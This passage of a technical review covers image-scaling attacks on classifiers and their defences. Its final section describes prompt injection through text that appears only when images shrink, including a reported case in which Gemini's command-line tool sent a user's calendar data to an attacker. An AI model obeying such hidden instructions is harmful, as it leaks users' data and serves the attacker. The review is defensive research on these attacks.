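Their explanation is that the filter, on average, gives every pixel the same weight. In a simplified version with a 3 by 3 window, a given source pixel has a one-in-nine chance of being copied to each of the nine positions. If the resizing algorithm gives position i a weight kᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the source pixel's expected weight is:

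(1/9)·k₁ + (1/9)·k₂ + … + (1/9)·k₉ = 1/9

This is true whatever the individual weights are. All pixels have equal influence, so the attacker has no particular pixels on which to concentrate the perturbation. The attacker can calculate this average without querying the system, using a form of Expectation over Transformation, but the calculation reveals no weakness to exploit.

Area scaling weights all pixels equally without the random filter's noise. Gao and colleagues confirmed that neither OpenCV's area scaling nor Pillow's bilinear scaling gave their attack an advantage. They recommend such algorithms over added filters, but note that switching may require changing software libraries or retraining the network.

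These defences only take away the attacker's extra advantage. The classifier behind them is as vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples as it was before.

The advantage also disappears when the perturbation budget uses the L∞ norm. Resizing helps an attacker by letting them change fewer pixels, but L∞ measures only the largest change to any value, so leaving the other pixels unchanged doesn't save any of the budget. If no source value changes by more than 8/255, an average of those values can't change by more than 8/255 either.

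### Exact recovery and longer pipelines

Later work found a better way to attack in two steps. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, first submit images that already have the network's input size, so that resizing leaves them unchanged. Once they have a small adversarial example x′, they calculate the smallest change to the full-size original X that shrinks to it exactly:

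X′ = X + M⁺(x′ − MX)

M is the matrix that describes the resizing, and its pseudo-inverse M⁺ gives the solution with the smallest L2 norm. The two-step attack that Gao and colleagues tried was weak because approximation error could push the image back across the class boundary, but this solution leaves no such error.

The table gives the average L2 length of HopSkipJump's perturbations on ImageNet, with nearest-neighbour scaling from 1,024 to 224 pixels. The lengths are for the full-size image and are not divided by the scaling ratio. A smaller number means a stronger attack.

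| Attack | Any wrong label | One chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier without resizing | 3.6 | 32.2 |
| Attack that ignores the resizing | 16.5 | 153.4 |
| Scaling-aware noise sampling | 3.9 | 112.6 |
| Small attack, then exact recovery | 3.7 | 33.3 |

Scaling-aware sampling worked well when the attacker would accept any wrong label, but exact recovery worked far better when the attacker wanted a particular one. The comparison didn't include the median filter, which this formula can't reverse because the filter isn't a fixed matrix.

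Attackers gain less from knowing the preprocessing when it has several steps. Sitawarin and colleagues tested a system that resized images from 1,024 to 256 pixels, cropped them to 224 and rounded the values to 8 bits. With another attack aimed at a chosen label, the average perturbation was 122.4 when the attacker ignored these steps and 144.9 with scaling-aware sampling. A method designed for the whole sequence needed a perturbation of 97.9, about a fifth smaller than when the attacker ignored the steps.

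Keeping the preprocessing secret gives little protection. Sitawarin and colleagues find two images that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels, so almost any further change to the network's input will alter a label. They then guess the resizing method and change the images in ways that it would cancel out. If both labels stay the same through repeated trials, the guess is probably right. On publicly hosted models, identifying the preprocessing took about 49 queries on average for common settings and 632 when the network's input could be anywhere from 200 to 800 pixels wide.

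### Images that become adversarial after preprocessing

An attacker can also use preprocessing to get past detectors of adversarial examples. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, make images that a network classifies correctly at full size and misclassifies after scaling and JPEG compression. If P is the preprocessing, y the true label and x′ the altered image, they want:

f_check(x′) = y and f_target(P(x′)) ≠ y, with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 16/255

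The attack combines two perturbations. A generator network first produces broad, smooth changes that cause the error. An optimiser then adds fine detail that makes the image's internal features resemble those of the original photograph again. Scaling and compression remove much of the fine detail but leave the smooth changes, so the error appears.

The attacker builds the images on a network of their own, such as ResNet-50, without querying the target, and relies on the effect carrying over to other networks. They don't know the exact preprocessing, so they train with random image sizes between 400 and 500 pixels and random JPEG quality settings between 20 and 80. The standard test used images of 448 by 448 pixels and a JPEG quality setting of 50.

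After preprocessing, the attack fooled eight "robust" networks 96.3% of the time on average, 13.5 percentage points more than the best earlier attack. Only four of the eight had undergone adversarial training, in older forms than the PGD training that withstood adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10. The result therefore doesn't show how well a PGD-trained network would resist the attack at this budget.

Before preprocessing, adversarially trained networks labelled 84.3% of the images correctly, and normally trained networks labelled 63.0% correctly. An existing detector of adversarial examples missed 89.2% of the images, about four times as many as with the earlier attacks. Decamouflage's filters and spectrum test exposed an ordinary scaling attack but found nothing unusual in the example that Zou and colleagues show.

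Zou and colleagues tested their attack against eight defences, including JPEG compression, random resizing and DiffPure. It generally did better against them than other attacks that transfer between networks did. It succeeded 94.3% of the time against HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial noise, probably because the attack's changes to the image are smooth and HGD mainly removes fine noise. Cropping, padding, filtering or sharpening the image before the usual preprocessing still left the success rate above 89%.

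The choice of resizing algorithm made little difference, even with area scaling among those tested. Area scaling averages pixels, which prevents an attacker from concentrating changes on a few influential ones, but this attack depends only on the loss of fine detail, which averaging also causes. The standard test also included JPEG compression, and combining resizing with compression worked better than using either alone.

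The most promising countermeasure is to run detectors on the preprocessed image. Preprocessing should remove most of the camouflage and leave something close to an ordinary adversarial example, which the same detector caught much more often. A second network that checks labels would often have to shrink the image anyway, because many networks have a fixed input size. A system could also compare the labels before and after preprocessing, because the camouflage works only if they differ. Both suggestions are inferences from how the attack works, and an attacker might adapt to either check.

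Removing the preprocessing would keep the images harmless but wouldn't protect the classifier. Zou and colleagues point out that the attacker could then leave out the camouflage and send an ordinary adversarial example. In one test, the smooth perturbation alone succeeded more than 92% of the time, although only 7.2% of those images passed the label check.

### Text that appears when an image shrinks

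Vision-language models often receive resized images too, and some can act on text in those images. An attacker can use this for prompt injection, giving a model instructions that its user didn't intend. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an image that looked harmless at full size but revealed written instructions when shrunk. When a user uploaded it to Google's Gemini command-line tool, the model sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address. The tool was connected to an automation service whose default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

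The Trail of Bits attack on bicubic scaling hides the text in a dark part of the picture. It brightens the pixels that the algorithm weights most heavily, so the background turns red in the shrunken copy while the letters stay black. The company also demonstrated attacks on Google Assistant, Vertex AI Studio and Genspark. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusts such images based on the model's replies, and reports a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt.

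*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* uses an image generator to build hidden text into busy scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. An attack counts as successful if a model misses the text at 512 by 512 pixels but reports it after the image is shrunk. Across four commercial models, the attack succeeded 58.75% of the time at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128 and 5.60% at 336 by 336. It therefore mainly threatens systems that shrink images drastically.

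Defences against ordinary scaling attacks had almost no effect. In a separate test on 100 images with an open model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 67% with area scaling or median reconstruction, 69% with JPEG compression followed by area scaling, and 67–68% with blurring or random masking. The letters are probably broad patterns of light and dark, which averaging preserves.

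ScaleGuard, the detector that looks for text that appears in shrunken copies of an image but not at full size, worked better. It uses nine copies, one for each combination of three sizes and three resizing methods. On 70 attack images, it reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%.

In the adaptive test, the attacker had access to the finished detector, selected eight images that had evaded it and retrained the image generator on them, for one round only. On 40 new images, the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it, so ScaleGuard stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With a stricter rule for counting successes, the rates were 17.5% and 7.5% (7 and 3 images), and these counts are too small to be sure of the difference. The retraining made the images harder to detect but less effective even without the detector.

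A model that reads hidden text may not obey it. When two AI agents browsed web pages containing these images, they took actions that served the attacker in about 4% of trials, compared with about 2% for images from a simpler generator. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, showing users the image the model receives, and requiring their confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.
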